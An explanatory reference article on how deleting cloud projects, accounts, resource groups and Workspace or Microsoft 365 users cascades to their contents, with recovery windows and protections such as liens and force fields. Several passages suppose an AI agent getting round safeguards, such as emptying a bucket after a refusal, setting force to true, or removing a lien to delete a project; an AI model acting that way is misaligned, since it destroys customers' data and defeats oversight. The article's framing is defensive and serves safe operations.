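# What one deletion removes: cloud projects, user accounts and other containers in hosted software, and what an AI agent can know beforehand

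## What can happen to the contents when a container is deleted?

Customers of cloud platforms and software-as-a-service products keep files, databases and whole virtual machines on the vendor's computers. Vendors group these resources into containers. A container is any object that holds or owns others, such as a project, a user account, a parent record or a code repository, and whatever it holds or owns is a contained resource. An administrator can delete a container from the vendor's web page, and a program can delete one through the vendor's API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a service accepts from other software. Either way, the deletion usually affects the contents too, and the effect differs between vendors and sometimes between two API calls offered by the same vendor.

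On Google Cloud, where companies rent computing power and storage from Google, the request that shuts down a project takes one line. Without the server's address, the example in Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects* is:

`DELETE /v3/projects/my-project-123`

To delete a Google Cloud project, the caller supplies only the project's name. The project may hold most of what a company runs, including virtual machines, databases, encryption keys and buckets (the top-level folders of Google's file storage). Google Cloud's *Resource Manager overview* states that each of these resources belongs to exactly one project. A resource's lifecycle is tied to its immediate parent, according to Google Cloud's *About resource hierarchy*, so deleting the project also deletes the resources in it.

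The obvious place for a programmer to look is the endpoint page, the page of the API reference that describes one request, its parameters and its reply. Google Cloud's endpoint page for deleting a project, *Method: projects.delete*, does not mention the project's contents. It covers the change in the project's state from ACTIVE to DELETE_REQUESTED, the request body (which must be empty) and the reply, an "Operation", which is a record for following a job in progress. The administrator guide, Google Cloud's help page for people who do the task by hand, states that Google Cloud permanently deletes the project and all its resources after 30 days.

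A call's fan-out is everything that the call deletes, disables or changes. The same line above might remove an empty, abandoned test project or take down a company's production systems.

To shut down a project in Google's web console, an administrator has to enter the project's ID, which gives them a chance to notice a wrong name. The API has no such step. An agent, an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a vendor's API, with limited human supervision, will usually use the API. Google already supplies tools for agents, and Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes one that runs commands from gcloud, Google's command-line program, and warns in capitals that it is potentially destructive. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools.) The reference forbids agents to run certain commands, including those for authentication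 and billing, but not project deletion. It is unclear whether the tool would shut down a project, because Google Cloud's *Use the Cloud CLI remote MCP server* gives only a partial list of unsupported commands and warns that the list can change without notice. The tool runs commands with the caller's own permissions. Google has been more careful with Resource Manager, the service that includes the project deletion call. Google Cloud's *MCP Reference* lists only one tool on that service's agent server, a search for projects.

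### Five designs

Database designers faced this problem long before cloud vendors did. In a relational database, one row can point to another through a foreign key, a column that holds the other row's identifier. For example, each row in a table of orders might hold the number of the customer who placed the order. Whoever sets up the tables chooses what happens to the orders when someone deletes the customer. Supabase's *Cascade Deletes*, a help page from a company that hosts databases, lists the options. RESTRICT aborts the deletion, CASCADE deletes the orders as well, SET DEFAULT points them at a default customer, and SET NULL leaves the customer column blank. NO ACTION works like RESTRICT, except that the database can postpone the check until the end of a transaction. Hosted services use much the same designs for much larger objects, and many add a delay before the deletion becomes final.

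**The service may refuse to delete a container that is not empty.** Google Cloud's *Method: folders.delete* allows a folder, which groups projects, to be deleted only if it contains no folders or projects in the ACTIVE state. A folder full of projects already awaiting deletion therefore counts as empty. Google Cloud also refuses to delete a bucket that holds any live objects or older versions of objects, but allows the deletion if only soft-deleted objects or unfinished uploads remain.

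Amazon Web Services (AWS) may refuse or allow the deletion of a user that still has items attached, depending on whether the request is made through the API or the web console. Its Identity and Access Management service, IAM, controls who may do what in an account, and an IAM user is an identity with its own password, keys and permissions. According to AWS's *DeleteUser*, a program must first remove nine kinds of attached item, including the password, access keys and group memberships. If any remain, the API rejects the request with a DeleteConflict error whose message describes them. The web console removes most of these items automatically, including the password, group memberships, policies embedded in the user and any device for multi-factor login, according to AWS's *Remove or deactivate an IAM user*. The administrator still has to deactivate active access keys beforehand. Someone who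 learned the API's behaviour and then switched to the console, as an agent that can use a browser might, would wrongly expect the console to refuse in the same way.

A refusal also shows the caller that the container has contents, but it protects those contents only if the caller treats it as a reason to reconsider. The instructions for Google's gcloud tool direct agents to respond to an error by analysing it, correcting the syntax or flags, and retrying. That is sensible for a mistyped command, but an agent that treated "the bucket is not empty" as another error to fix would empty the bucket and try again.

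A **cascade** is the automatic deletion of objects because something they depend on was deleted. Shutting down a project does this on a large scale, and it bypasses checks that protect the containers inside the project. For example, the API rejects a request to delete a bucket that still contains objects, but it runs that check only when the request is for the bucket itself. Shutting down the whole project involves no such request, so the bucket is deleted along with everything else.

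**The contents can pass to a new owner.** Databases can do this with the SET DEFAULT rule. If each support ticket points to an employee and the default is the team's manager, deleting an employee's record reassigns their tickets to the manager. A vendor can also avoid the handover by making the organization the owner from the start. For example, Google Cloud projects in a company's account belong to the organization, so they stay active when the employee who created them leaves.

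**The contents can be orphaned**, meaning they survive but no longer have an owner. With SET NULL, the tickets would still exist, but the employee field would be blank. Anyone searching for them by employee would not find them, and if permissions came from the owner, perhaps nobody could open them.

A **soft delete** hides or disables an object for a time, during which someone can restore it. Google's *Soft delete*, part of the company's public guidance on API design, requires the delete method for such a resource only to mark it as deleted. A separate method must be available to undo this. The service can permanently delete the resource after a reasonable time (Google's example is 30 days) and should document when that happens. Since April 2026, the guidance has also covered an "expunge" method, which deletes a resource immediately and permanently and must require a separate permission.

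A resource's recovery window is the time after its deletion in which someone can still restore it. A container and its contents can have different windows. The owner of a Google Cloud project has 30 days to restore it, but Google Cloud may delete the files in its buckets after 7. AWS gives an IAM user no recovery window. Soft delete also doesn't keep a system available to its users, because a project becomes unusable as soon as the shutdown begins.

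Soft delete, the fifth design, determines when a deletion becomes irreversible, while the other four (refusal, cascade, reassignment and orphaning) determine what happens to the contents. A vendor can therefore combine soft delete with any design that lets the deletion go ahead. Project shutdown, for example, is a cascade with soft delete. An agent that reads only "recoverable for 30 days" knows how long the deletion can be undone but could still be wrong about what it affects.

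### Google's rule for deleting a parent

Google's API Improvement Proposals (AIPs), the design guidance that also covers soft delete, include a rule on which of these designs its APIs should use. AIP-135, *Standard methods*, uses the example of a publisher that has books. A plain request to delete the publisher must fail with the error FAILED_PRECONDITION if any books are present. API designers who want to allow a cascade should add a true-or-false field named `force` to the request, which the caller must set to true to delete the books along with the publisher. Google's reason is that deletion is usually permanent and rebuilding the lost children "may be quite difficult". A singleton child, which exists exactly once for each parent and whose lifecycle is tied to the parent's, does not block the deletion. The page's changelog dates the passage on parents deleted without a force field to June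 2024, so older APIs may not follow it.

With the `force` field, the caller has to request the cascade explicitly. Trying first without `force` is an easy precaution, because that request either deletes an empty container or changes nothing. The field doesn't show which books the cascade will delete. A program that sets `force` to true on every request, out of habit or to get past an error, loses this protection.

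A request to shut down a project has no `force` field, only the project's name and an empty body. This is probably because Google's guidance does not require one. Google's *Delete methods* describes an automated check that flags a delete request without a `force` field when the resource has children in the same service. Projects belong to Resource Manager, while virtual machines and buckets belong to Compute Engine and Cloud Storage, so the guidance may not cover project shutdown, the largest cascading deletion on the platform. This is an inference from the wording of the check, but it fits the folder rule well, since the API refuses to delete a folder that contains projects, and folders and projects belong to the same service.

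Cloud Endpoints, which customers use to manage their own APIs, is an exception because Google treats Endpoints services as child resources of a project. In an example from Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting project deletion*, trying to delete a project that still contains Endpoints fails with FAILED_PRECONDITION and the message "active child resource". Once the Endpoints services are removed, the same call can succeed however many virtual machines the project still contains. An agent that had resolved this error could easily conclude, wrongly, that the call checks for contents in general.

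### Things that a deletion breaks without removing

The container owns the things discussed so far, such as a file in a user's account. Things outside a container can also depend on something inside it by referring to it. A deletion can break such a reference without deleting the thing that depends on it.

An IAM user in AWS can own inline policies, which are permissions written into the user itself, and can refer to managed policies, which exist separately and which an administrator can attach to many users. When someone deletes the user in the AWS console, AWS deletes the inline policies but only detaches the managed ones. Because the user refers to the managed policies and not the reverse, the deletion doesn't affect other users who have them.

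The damage comes from references that point into the container from outside it. Customers of Google Cloud can encrypt their data with keys that they manage themselves, and Google Cloud's *Best practices for using CMEKs* advises them to keep those keys in a separate project from the data. This is good security practice because it separates the people who administer the keys from the people who use them, but it also produces a project that looks nearly empty. The project would contain some keys but no databases or files, so an agent told to clear out unused projects might reasonably put it near the top of the list for deletion.

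Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud HSM for Google Workspace* describes how deleting a Google Cloud project can affect data in Google Workspace, Google's office suite. Some companies encrypt their Workspace data with keys stored in a Google Cloud project. If someone deletes that project, Google purges it and all its keys after 30 days. The encrypted data remains in Workspace but is permanently inaccessible. It is still part of the fan-out, which includes whatever a call disables.

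Service accounts, which are identities for programs rather than people, create the same kind of dependence on a smaller scale. Google Cloud's *Delete and undelete service accounts* warns that deleting one removes the access that applications had through it. The applications remain.

Google protects some of these references but not others. A lien blocks a project's deletion until someone removes the lien. According to Google Cloud's *Protect projects with liens*, Google can place one automatically, for instance when a project shares its network with other projects or when a customer allows the project's service accounts to be attached to resources elsewhere. Google recommends that customers place the lien themselves on projects that hold encryption keys. A lien is therefore good evidence that something outside the project depends on it, but its absence does little to rule that out.

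### Why the customer cannot look up the rule

A database owner can check beforehand which design applies to each link. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, has a built-in table of its foreign keys, documented in *referential_constraints*. The table's `delete_rule` column holds CASCADE, RESTRICT, SET NULL, SET DEFAULT or NO ACTION for each key, so the owner can trace a deletion from table to table before running it. For example, if orders cascade from customers and invoices point to orders under RESTRICT, the owner can tell that deleting a customer whose orders have invoices will fail.

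Even in a database, permissions can limit which delete rules an agent can see. PostgreSQL shows a foreign key only to users who own the table that contains it or hold some privilege on that table beyond reading. An agent with a read-only account, which a careful administrator might give it, can't see any of the delete rules.

The customer of a hosted service has no such table to consult. The rule that decides what else a deletion removes is part of a program that runs on the vendor's machines. The GNU Project's *Who Does That Server Really Serve?* makes this point as part of a campaign against such services, but the point holds whether or not one supports the campaign. Users of ordinary proprietary software lack the source code but have the executable file, which a determined person can study. With a hosted service, the executable is on someone else's server, "where the users can't see or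 touch it".

The customer can usually get an inventory, which is a list of the resources in a particular container at one time. A project's inventory might show forty virtual machines and six buckets. It does not show that the contents of the buckets may be gone after a week while most of the rest is recoverable for a month, or that a key in the list unlocks documents in another product. A database owner can work out the result of a deletion from the inventory and the deletion rule. The customer of a hosted service has the inventory, as far as permissions allow, but has to learn the rule from what the vendor has published or from a trial deletion of a container that nobody needs.

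## What does closing a cloud project or account remove, and when?

Google has published most of its rules for deleting Google Cloud projects in two documents. The administrator guide gives the steps and dates that a customer sees. A separate description of how Google deletes customer data, last updated in May 2024, covers what happens inside Google's systems.

When someone shuts down a project, Google Cloud makes it unusable immediately, emails a notice to that person and to the company's technical contacts, and disconnects the project from its billing account. The project then stays in the DELETE_REQUESTED state for its 30-day recovery window.

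Google Cloud is vaguer on the endpoint page, where it writes that the deletion "starts at an unspecified time" and that the project becomes inaccessible at that point. The delay may be only seconds, but an agent can't conclude that the shutdown failed just because a server still responds after the call. The project's state is a better guide, and the agent can read it with `gcloud projects describe`.

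The email is a weak safeguard. According to Google Cloud's *User data deletion*, a page about a tool for migrating virtual machines, Google sends it on a "best effort" basis, and the shutdown goes ahead even if the message fails to send. If the company has listed no technical contact, Google doesn't write to the fallback contact. This matters more when an agent makes the request, because the agent may well be running under a service account, whose email nobody reads. A company with no technical contact might then find out about the shutdown only when its services stop working.

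### How Google carries out the deletion

When a project is shut down, Google Cloud sends a suspension signal to every product that holds resources under the project's unique number. Compute Engine, the virtual machine service, suspends its operations for that project. Tables in Bigtable, one of Google's databases, enter a recovery period of up to 30 days. When the period ends, Google sends the same products a second signal to start logical deletion. Most storage and database products then mark the space as free and overwrite it over time. Google repeats the signal if necessary and treats the project's deletion as complete once every product has acknowledged it.

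According to this description, the service that receives the delete request only sends out a number, and the individual products delete the resources. Google also lets each product set its own recovery period within the company's overall timeline, which is probably why some resources disappear earlier than others. The reply to the delete request doesn't list what will be deleted, perhaps because the service that writes it doesn't have that list.

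The customer cannot recover anything once the 30 days are over, although Google's description also gives longer periods that an agent could mistake for recovery windows. Google generally takes about two months from the request to remove data from active systems, and it commits to removing the data from backups within about 180 days. In Cloud Storage, Google can also destroy the encryption keys for the deleted data, which makes the data unreadable even before it is overwritten.

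Some other actions delete projects too. Deleting a personal Google account deletes every project that its holder solely owns and that belongs to no organization. Another example involves application management, a feature that an administrator can switch on for a folder and that comes with a special "management project". According to Google Cloud, disabling the feature automatically deletes that project. The command for this is:

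`gcloud resource-manager capabilities update folders/FOLDER_ID/capabilities/app-management --no-enable`

The command doesn't refer to deletion or a project, so an agent that screened its commands for words like "delete" would let it through.

### Exceptions to the 30 days

Cloud Storage has a possible 7-day limit, and Pub/Sub, which passes messages between programs, may also delete data early, though Google Cloud gives no figure for Pub/Sub. Google adds that the chance of recovering a resource depends on its dependencies. If an owner restored a photo-sharing site on the tenth day, for example, its virtual machines might return without the photos.

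Restoring a project quickly doesn't end the outage right away either. Google does not reconnect the billing account, so somebody has to link it by hand and may have to wait a few hours before the link works. Some services need a manual restart. All services can take up to 36 hours to function fully, and OAuth clients, which let an application's users sign in through Google, may take 1 to 3 days. Even if an administrator noticed an agent's mistake within five minutes, customers who sign in through Google might be unable to log in for days.

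An agent that shuts down a project by mistake may also be unable to restore it. Shutting down a project requires the permission `resourcemanager.projects.delete`, while restoring one requires `resourcemanager.projects.undelete`, and an administrator can grant the first without the second.

The project's ID cannot be reused after the final deletion, so Google advises customers who want to keep an ID to delete the resources inside the project and leave the project itself in place. Google does not mention at that point in the guide that individually deleted resources do not get the project's 30-day recovery window. They can be recovered only within their own product's window, if it has one.

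Trying to save money can shorten the recovery period in the same way. Customers can run Oracle's databases inside Google Cloud, and Google Cloud's *Shut down and restore a project with Oracle resources* warns that billing for them continues during the recovery period. Deleting the databases before the project stops the charges, but the databases then can't be recovered.

Google's general guide recommends disabling billing before a shutdown, because charges may otherwise continue until the end of the billing cycle. It is unclear whether disabling billing can itself cause data loss. In *Billing restored but Compute Engine resources missing*, Odunsi described virtual machines that had vanished after Google suspended a billing account for non-payment. A reply on the forum warned that some resources might be deleted while billing is closed, and might not be fully recoverable even within 30 days.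 This is weak evidence about disabling billing deliberately, because it is a single case and involved an unpaid bill. Still, an agent would be safer leaving billing enabled until it had confirmed that nobody needed the data.

### What a lien can and cannot stop

A lien on a project blocks a shutdown whether it is requested through the API or the web console. According to Google Cloud, a lien can block only the permission to delete the project. An agent with enough other permissions could therefore still delete every virtual machine and bucket inside.

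Each lien has a reason, written in ordinary language, and an origin, which identifies the user or system that created it. Anyone who can view the project's basic details can list its liens. Listing them is an unusually good check for an agent, because it takes one command and may return a colleague's explanation of why the project matters.

Google automatically places a lien on any project that contains Oracle databases to protect it from deletion. Google describes one lien on the project, while Oracle's *Deleting Google Cloud Projects* describes a lien for each database resource, all of which the owner has to remove. Google does not automatically place liens on projects with committed use discounts, which are lower prices in return for a promise to keep paying for a fixed period. It only recommends that customers add a lien themselves, although deleting such a project can cancel the discounts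 or cause unexpected charges.

Google Cloud's *Protect project liens by using Privileged Access Manager* says the basic Owner role includes permission to remove liens. An agent running as Owner could therefore remove a lien and delete the project in two commands. Google's remedy is to take the Owner role away from users and create a separate role that can only change liens. A user who needs that role has to request it, a second person has to approve, and the role expires after a set time, such as one hour. This works well against an agent that would remove a lien just to get past an error, because the agent can't approve its own request.

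The same tutorial ends by recommending that readers delete the project they created for it, as the "easiest way to eliminate billing". That is reasonable for a practice project, but an agent that had picked up the habit from tutorials could do a lot of harm by deleting a real one.

Liens can also remain after they are no longer needed. *Cannot delete project due to Dialogflow V1 agent lien*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a project that the user could not shut down because an obsolete chatbot had left a lien on it. Google denied the user permission to remove the lien. An agent that finds a lien should still stop and ask someone, but sometimes the project will turn out to be abandoned after all.

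### Warnings based on recent activity

Google Cloud's *Change risk recommendations* describes a service that automatically warns users who are about to delete a heavily used project. It judges importance from the project's API calls, network traffic, use of Google's services and billing, and looks at use within the last 30 days. Melnyk and Wang (2023) announced the service in *Active Assist change risk recommenders*. They wrote that it uses machine learning to find the resources with the most usage and dependencies relative to others in the same organization. As a reason for building it, they said that customers often delete important projects by accident, partly because dependencies between projects are hard to see.

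How the warning reaches the caller depends on the tool:

- In the web console it appears automatically, but only for users who have permission to view these recommendations. A missing warning may therefore mean a missing permission.
- With the gcloud command-line tool, the caller has to add `--recommend=yes`. The command then aborts if Google considers the deletion unsafe.
- A program that uses the API has to query a separate service, the Recommender API, before it sends the delete request. The delete request itself has no field for this.

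An agent is usually in one of the last two situations, so it gets a warning only if it or whoever wrote its instructions knows to ask for one.

The warnings should be good at catching a wrong name. If an agent means to delete a test project but types the production project's name, the production project will almost certainly have been busy in the last month. The warnings are much worse at catching important projects with little recent activity, such as an archive kept for legal reasons, a standby copy of a system kept for disasters, or a program that runs once a year at tax time.

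Google Cloud also has an *Unattended project recommender*, which analyses API, network and service activity, among other things, to find forgotten projects that a company might want to remove. It could recommend deleting the tax program while the other tool gives no warning. Both tools rely largely on recent activity, so they are likely to make the same mistake about the same project, and an agent might mistake their agreement for two separate pieces of evidence that the project is safe to delete. A lien is better protection for a project with little recent activity, if somebody has added one.

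The change risk service counts each service account's authentications over the previous 90 days. An agent could query it for each service account in a project before shutting the project down. That would cover two more months than the project's own check, but would still miss the tax program for most of the year.

### Effects on other projects

Google's shutdown guide does not mention effects on other projects. A reader has to look for them in the pages for individual services, such as those that describe what stops working without a particular encryption key or service account.

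A company can keep a shared network in one project, called the host project, and let machines in other projects, called service projects, connect to it. Deleting the host project would cut all those machines off from the network, so it is one of the projects that get an automatic lien.

Deleting a service project can also break things in other projects. A load balancer, which distributes incoming requests among servers, can sit in one project and send traffic to servers in another. Google Cloud's *Deprovision Shared VPC* says administrators must remove the load balancer's references to those servers before deleting the service project that holds them. To do so, they have to edit the load balancer's settings in the other project, which may belong to a different team. Google's list of common errors that block a project's deletion does not include these references, so it is unclear whether the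 API would refuse the deletion or leave the load balancer pointing at servers that no longer exist.

Service accounts have a similar gap. The documented automatic lien covers service accounts that other projects can attach to their own resources. Google's examples of automatic liens do not include a service account that only has permission to read data in another project, such as one that a program on the company's own premises uses to make nightly backups. If there is no lien, shutting down the service account's project would stop the backups without changing anything in the project whose data they protect.

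### The closest equivalents on Azure and AWS

On Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, resources belong to a resource group, and resource groups belong to a subscription, which is also the unit for billing. On AWS, the nearest equivalent to a Google Cloud project is a whole account. The time a customer has to undo a mistaken deletion is different for each of these four containers.

| Action | What stops at once | What the vendor purges, and when | What can block the request |
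|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down a Google Cloud project | The whole project | Most resources after 30 days; Cloud Storage possibly after 7; Pub/Sub possibly early | Liens; Cloud Endpoints services; being a folder's management project |
| Delete an Azure resource group | Each resource, as Azure deletes it | Everything, as part of the deletion; some resource types have their own soft delete | Locks; backup data; connections to resources in other groups |
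| Cancel an Azure subscription | Virtual machines and most other services; storage becomes read-only | Data after 30 to 90 days; the subscription after 90 | Resources that Azure treats as non-cancellable |
| Close an AWS account | Access to its services, within several hours | Most content after 90 days; domain names possibly earlier | A quota on closures; active member accounts, if it is the organization's management account |

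Deleting an Azure resource group is the most dangerous of these for an agent because the group has no recovery window. Microsoft's *Azure Resource Manager resource group and resource deletion* calls the deletion irreversible. Customers may be able to restore some of the contents, such as encryption keys or stored files, if those resource types support soft delete, but sometimes they must have turned it on beforehand. An agent would be wrong to assume that a deleted resource group can be restored like a deleted Google Cloud project.

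Azure deletes the group's nested resources first, then resources that manage others, and then the rest. It sends a delete request for each resource, one by one, retries certain errors for 15 minutes by default, and then checks that each resource is gone. The deletion can fail if something in another group still depends on one of the resources. For example, Azure won't delete a virtual network while a virtual machine in another group is using it. This protects some outside dependencies even without a lock. But Azure may already have deleted other resources by the time one request fails, so an agent that receives an error should not assume that the group is intact.

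Azure's permissions are also misleading. To delete a resource group, a caller needs permission to delete resource groups, but not the resources inside. Microsoft says this overrides any exclusions in the caller's role. So if an administrator excluded deleting databases from an agent's role, a permission check would show that the agent couldn't delete a particular database, but the agent could still delete the resource group containing it.

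Microsoft writes on its endpoint page that deleting a resource group also deletes all of its resources and its template deployments, which are records of automated set-ups. Google's endpoint page for projects has no equivalent statement about resources.

When a customer cancels an Azure subscription, Azure shuts down the virtual machines and releases their temporary IP addresses, but the customer can still read stored files. According to Microsoft's *Cancel and delete your Azure subscription*, Microsoft permanently deletes the data after 30 to 90 days and automatically deletes the subscription after 90 days. Microsoft's *Azure subscription states* gives a range of 1 to 90 days, depending on the type of subscription, so 30 days isn't safe to rely on. According to the same page, a cancelled subscription rejects requests to create or change resources but still accepts requests to delete them.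 An agent that cancelled a subscription and then kept deleting resources inside it could destroy things that would otherwise have been recoverable for weeks.

A customer can delete the subscription sooner, but only after emptying it. The page for Azure's China service gives a waiting time of 3 days after cancellation, or 7 for subscriptions bought through a partner. Rahate (2026) asked in *How can I delete CSP-type subscriptions after deactivating them?* how to automate the deletion for partner subscriptions, and a Microsoft moderator replied that a program can cancel a subscription but that the final deletion is possible only in the web portal. An agent using the API can therefore start the 90-day countdown but can't delete the subscription before it ends. Microsoft's *az account subscription* describes the cancel command only as "Cancel subscription", and the command's `--yes` option skips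 the confirmation.

Azure sometimes refuses to cancel a subscription that looks empty. In *Can't cancel subscription* (85989021, 2024), a customer reported having no resources or resource groups but still getting an error about "non-cancellable resources". The cause in that case is unclear, but Azure's portal hides some types of resource by default, and these can prevent the final deletion of a subscription. A subscription may therefore still contain resources when the portal lists none.

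AWS makes standalone accounts harder to close than accounts that belong to a company's organization. To close a standalone account, someone must sign in to the web console as the root user, which has full control of the account, and type the account's ID. No API call can do this. An account in an organization (a "member account") can be closed through the API, and the request shown in AWS's *CloseAccount* contains only the account's ID. If the account is linked to one in AWS GovCloud, a separate part of AWS for US government work, the request closes both accounts, although it contains only one ID.

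AWS's equivalent command returns no output when it succeeds, so the caller learns even less than from Google's reply. The closure continues in the background for a few minutes. To follow it, the caller has to look up the account's status, which AWS changes from PENDING_CLOSURE to SUSPENDED.

AWS limits the damage a faulty script can do by letting an organization close only 10% of its member accounts in any 30 days, so one with 200 accounts could lose 20. But the limit is never lower than 10 accounts, so it doesn't protect a company with ten or fewer member accounts.

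A customer can recover the contents of a closed AWS account by reopening it within 90 days. An agent can't do this by itself, because the customer has to contact AWS Support and pay any outstanding balance within 30 days of the closure. After the 90 days, AWS deletes everything except the trails in CloudTrail, its logging service, which can keep recording events after the account has closed. A business may lose its domain names much sooner, while the rest of the account is still recoverable. AWS sends daily emails for up to five days, suspends the domain, and then either deletes it within 30 days or releases it to the company that registered it.

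AWS also warns that other accounts lose any access they had to the closed account's services, and regain it if the account reopens. Google's shutdown guide has no equivalent warning. AWS now has containers called projects as well, and closing one starts a 90-day period, not a 30-day one.

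## What is lost when a Google Workspace or Microsoft 365 user is deleted?

An employee's Google Workspace or Microsoft 365 account is also a container. It holds that person's mail, calendar and documents, including documents that colleagues may use every day. Companies routinely delete accounts when people leave, so an agent will probably be asked to delete an account more often than to shut down a cloud project.

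After 20 days, Google permanently deletes most of what the user owned. Microsoft deletes the account and mailbox after 30 days but normally keeps the files for about four months.

### What goes with a Google account

Deleting a Google Workspace user deletes data such as their Gmail messages, their main calendar and the files they own in Google Drive. It also deletes their YouTube videos, Blogger blogs, Google Sites websites, Google Play apps and, for teachers, the classes they own in Google Classroom. If a programmer published the company's Android app from their own work account, deleting that account could delete the app too.

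Files in a shared drive survive because the organization owns them. Groups that the user created also survive, even if the user was the only member. Google Cloud projects can be orphaned if the user doesn't belong to a Google Cloud organization.

Google's guide contradicts itself about secondary calendars, the extra ones people create for things like a team's holidays. One note says that from early 2026, Google deletes these calendars and all their events when it deletes their owner's account. Further down, the guide still lists shared calendars among the things Google doesn't delete, and adds that this will change in early 2026. Google most likely updated only one part of the guide. An agent that read only the outdated list would expect the team's calendar to survive, and Google says nobody can transfer a calendar after its owner's account is deleted.

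Colleagues immediately lose access to the deleted user's Google Drive files, including any shared spreadsheets they were working on. Google keeps the files for 20 days, but nobody can open them unless an administrator restores the user. Files that colleagues own but keep in the deleted user's folders are safe, although for 20 days people have to use Drive's search to find them. Google then moves them to each owner's own storage.

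All of this applies to organizations that have proved to Google that they own their internet domain. A team can also sign up by verifying only an email address. When such a team removes a user, Google converts the account into a personal one, and the former employee keeps any files that nobody has transferred. The company can no longer manage those files, and Google isn't obliged to delete them. An agent that follows the same procedure in both kinds of organization could destroy a company's files if the domain is verified and leave them with a former employee if it isn't.

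Google also advises against deleting a user to change a username, block someone temporarily or save the cost of a licence. On an annual plan, a company pays for the same number of licences after a deletion, so an agent told to cut costs by removing inactive accounts could lose the data without saving any money.

### Transferring a user's data to someone else

An administrator can prevent most of these losses by transferring the data first. Super administrators, who have full control of a company's Workspace, can also name a new owner during the deletion, but only for Drive files, the main calendar and reports in Data Studio, a tool for charts and dashboards. Other administrators have to transfer everything before they delete the user. During the deletion, Google asks them only to tick boxes confirming that they understand the impact.

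Even a super administrator has to deal with Gmail messages and Classroom classes before deleting the user. For apps on Google Play, Google advises asking the user to transfer them, which is difficult if the user has already left.

If a super administrator chooses to transfer a user's data while deleting the account, Google suspends the account until the transfer finishes, then deletes it. If the transfer fails, Google stops the deletion and leaves the data untouched.

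A successful transfer can still leave files that nobody can browse to. The super administrator can choose whether to include files that the user hadn't shared with anyone. Suppose Priya shares a budget with her team but keeps it in a folder that she shares with nobody, and the administrator leaves out her unshared files. Google might then transfer the budget to her manager without the folder. The budget has an owner but no location, so the manager won't come across it by clicking through folders. They can find it only by typing this into Drive's search box:

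`is:unorganized owner:me`

Conversely, if Priya kept private notes in a folder she shared with her team, Google might transfer the notes to her manager even though the administrator had excluded unshared files. Any files that Google doesn't transfer are deleted with the account.

Google's *Restore a deleted user's Drive files* says that an administrator who forgot to transfer a user's files can restore the user within 20 days, transfer the files and then delete the user again. The company may have reused the account's email address or licence in the meantime. If a new employee has the address, the administrator must rename or delete the new user before the deleted user can get it back. An agent following that instruction should rename the new user, since deleting them would create the same problem with their files.

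### How Microsoft deletes the account, mailbox and files

Microsoft 365 keeps an employee's user account in Entra ID, mailbox in Exchange Online and files in OneDrive. Each service has its own recovery window.

When an administrator deletes a user, Entra ID moves the account to a recycle bin for 30 days, but anyone with sufficient permissions can empty the bin sooner, which deletes the account permanently. In November 2026, Microsoft published documentation for a feature that limits this. *Hard Deletion Protection for Entra ID Directory Objects* (Redmond, 2026) explains that an administrator can protect an active account so that any attempt to delete it permanently fails during its first seven days in the bin. The administrator has to turn the protection on before the deletion and can never turn it off, so an agent shouldn't enable it without asking.

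Exchange Online soft-deletes the mailbox along with the account. According to Microsoft's *Delete or restore user mailboxes in Exchange Online*, an administrator can recover both within 30 days. The same page says Exchange keeps a mailbox for 30 days after Entra ID has purged the account, which could mean 60 days in all, but planning for 30 is safer.

Deleting the mailbox also deletes the account. Microsoft gives this example of a command for PowerShell, its command-line tool:

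`Remove-Mailbox -Identity "Walter Harp"`

The command mentions only a mailbox, but it also deletes Walter Harp's user account. An agent that meant to clear out an old mailbox would also lock him out of his other Microsoft services and start the countdown to his files being deleted.

Some companies keep their main list of users on their own servers and copy it to Microsoft automatically. Removing someone from that list also deletes their Microsoft 365 account, so an agent can delete the account without calling Microsoft's API.

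In that kind of company, recreating the user is a risky way to undo the mistake. Microsoft warns that if Entra ID has already purged the old account, and the company's server then sends a new one with the same mailbox identifier and an Exchange licence, Exchange permanently deletes the original mailbox. Elsewhere on the same page, Microsoft says that nearly the same situation produces a conflict error, which would leave the mailbox in place. It is better to restore the deleted user, and to do it from the service where the deletion began, because Microsoft warns that restoring from the other one will fail.

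OneDrive keeps its data the longest. The default is 30 days after the user's deletion, but administrators can choose any period up to 3,650 days, or about ten years, according to Microsoft's *Set the OneDrive retention for deleted users*. During this time, colleagues can still open files that the user shared with them, according to Microsoft's instructions for restoring a OneDrive. This is more convenient than Google's immediate cut-off, but a team could go on using a shared spreadsheet for weeks without realizing that its owner's account is gone.

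When the period ends, Microsoft moves the OneDrive to another recycle bin for 93 days, and colleagues lose access to the shared files. An administrator can restore them only through PowerShell.

By default, the user's manager gets access to the files and an email about the coming deletion. According to Microsoft's *OneDrive retention and deletion*, a second email follows seven days before the retention period ends. If Entra ID lists no manager for the user and the company hasn't named a secondary owner, nobody automatically gets access or a warning. An agent can check for both before it deletes a user.

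The timeline below starts on day 0, when an administrator deletes the user's account. It assumes default settings, no transfer, no legal hold and no early emptying of the recycle bin.

| Day | Google Workspace | Microsoft 365 account and mailbox | OneDrive files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody can open the user's mail or files; an administrator can restore them | Both stop working; an administrator can restore them | Colleagues can still open shared files; the manager gets access |
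| 20 | Google permanently deletes the mail and files | No change | No change |
| 23 | Already gone | No change | The manager gets a reminder |
| 30 | Already gone | Microsoft permanently deletes both | Microsoft moves them to a recycle bin; colleagues lose access |
| 123 | Already gone | Already gone | Microsoft permanently deletes them |

An agent that knew only the 30-day figure might tell a manager on day 40 that everything was lost, even though the OneDrive files would still be recoverable for almost three months. Someone who knew only OneDrive's longer recovery period could wait too long to recover the mailbox.

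Coworkers who use Microsoft 365 often keep their shared work in a group instead of one person's account. A Microsoft 365 group is a list of members with shared resources attached, including a mailbox, a calendar and a site for files on SharePoint, Microsoft's document service. It may also have a team in the chat program Teams and task plans in Planner. These resources remain when a member's account is deleted, but deleting the group removes them all. An administrator normally has 30 days to restore the group with its contents. Deleting the team in Teams also deletes the group, so an agent asked to remove an unused chat space could delete the department's files.

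### Removing the licence but keeping the account

Companies pay Microsoft for a licence for each user. When someone leaves, a company can save that money by removing the licence but keeping the account, hoping to keep the data too. According to *Unlicensed OneDrive Accounts* (2026), a post by the archiving software vendor Smikar, this is the most common shortcut when staff leave.

Removing a Microsoft 365 user's licence instead of deleting the user does not save the mailbox. Microsoft deletes the mail, contacts and calendar 30 days after the user loses the licence, the same deadline as for a deleted user. If an administrator restores the licence before then, the user gets the whole mailbox back.

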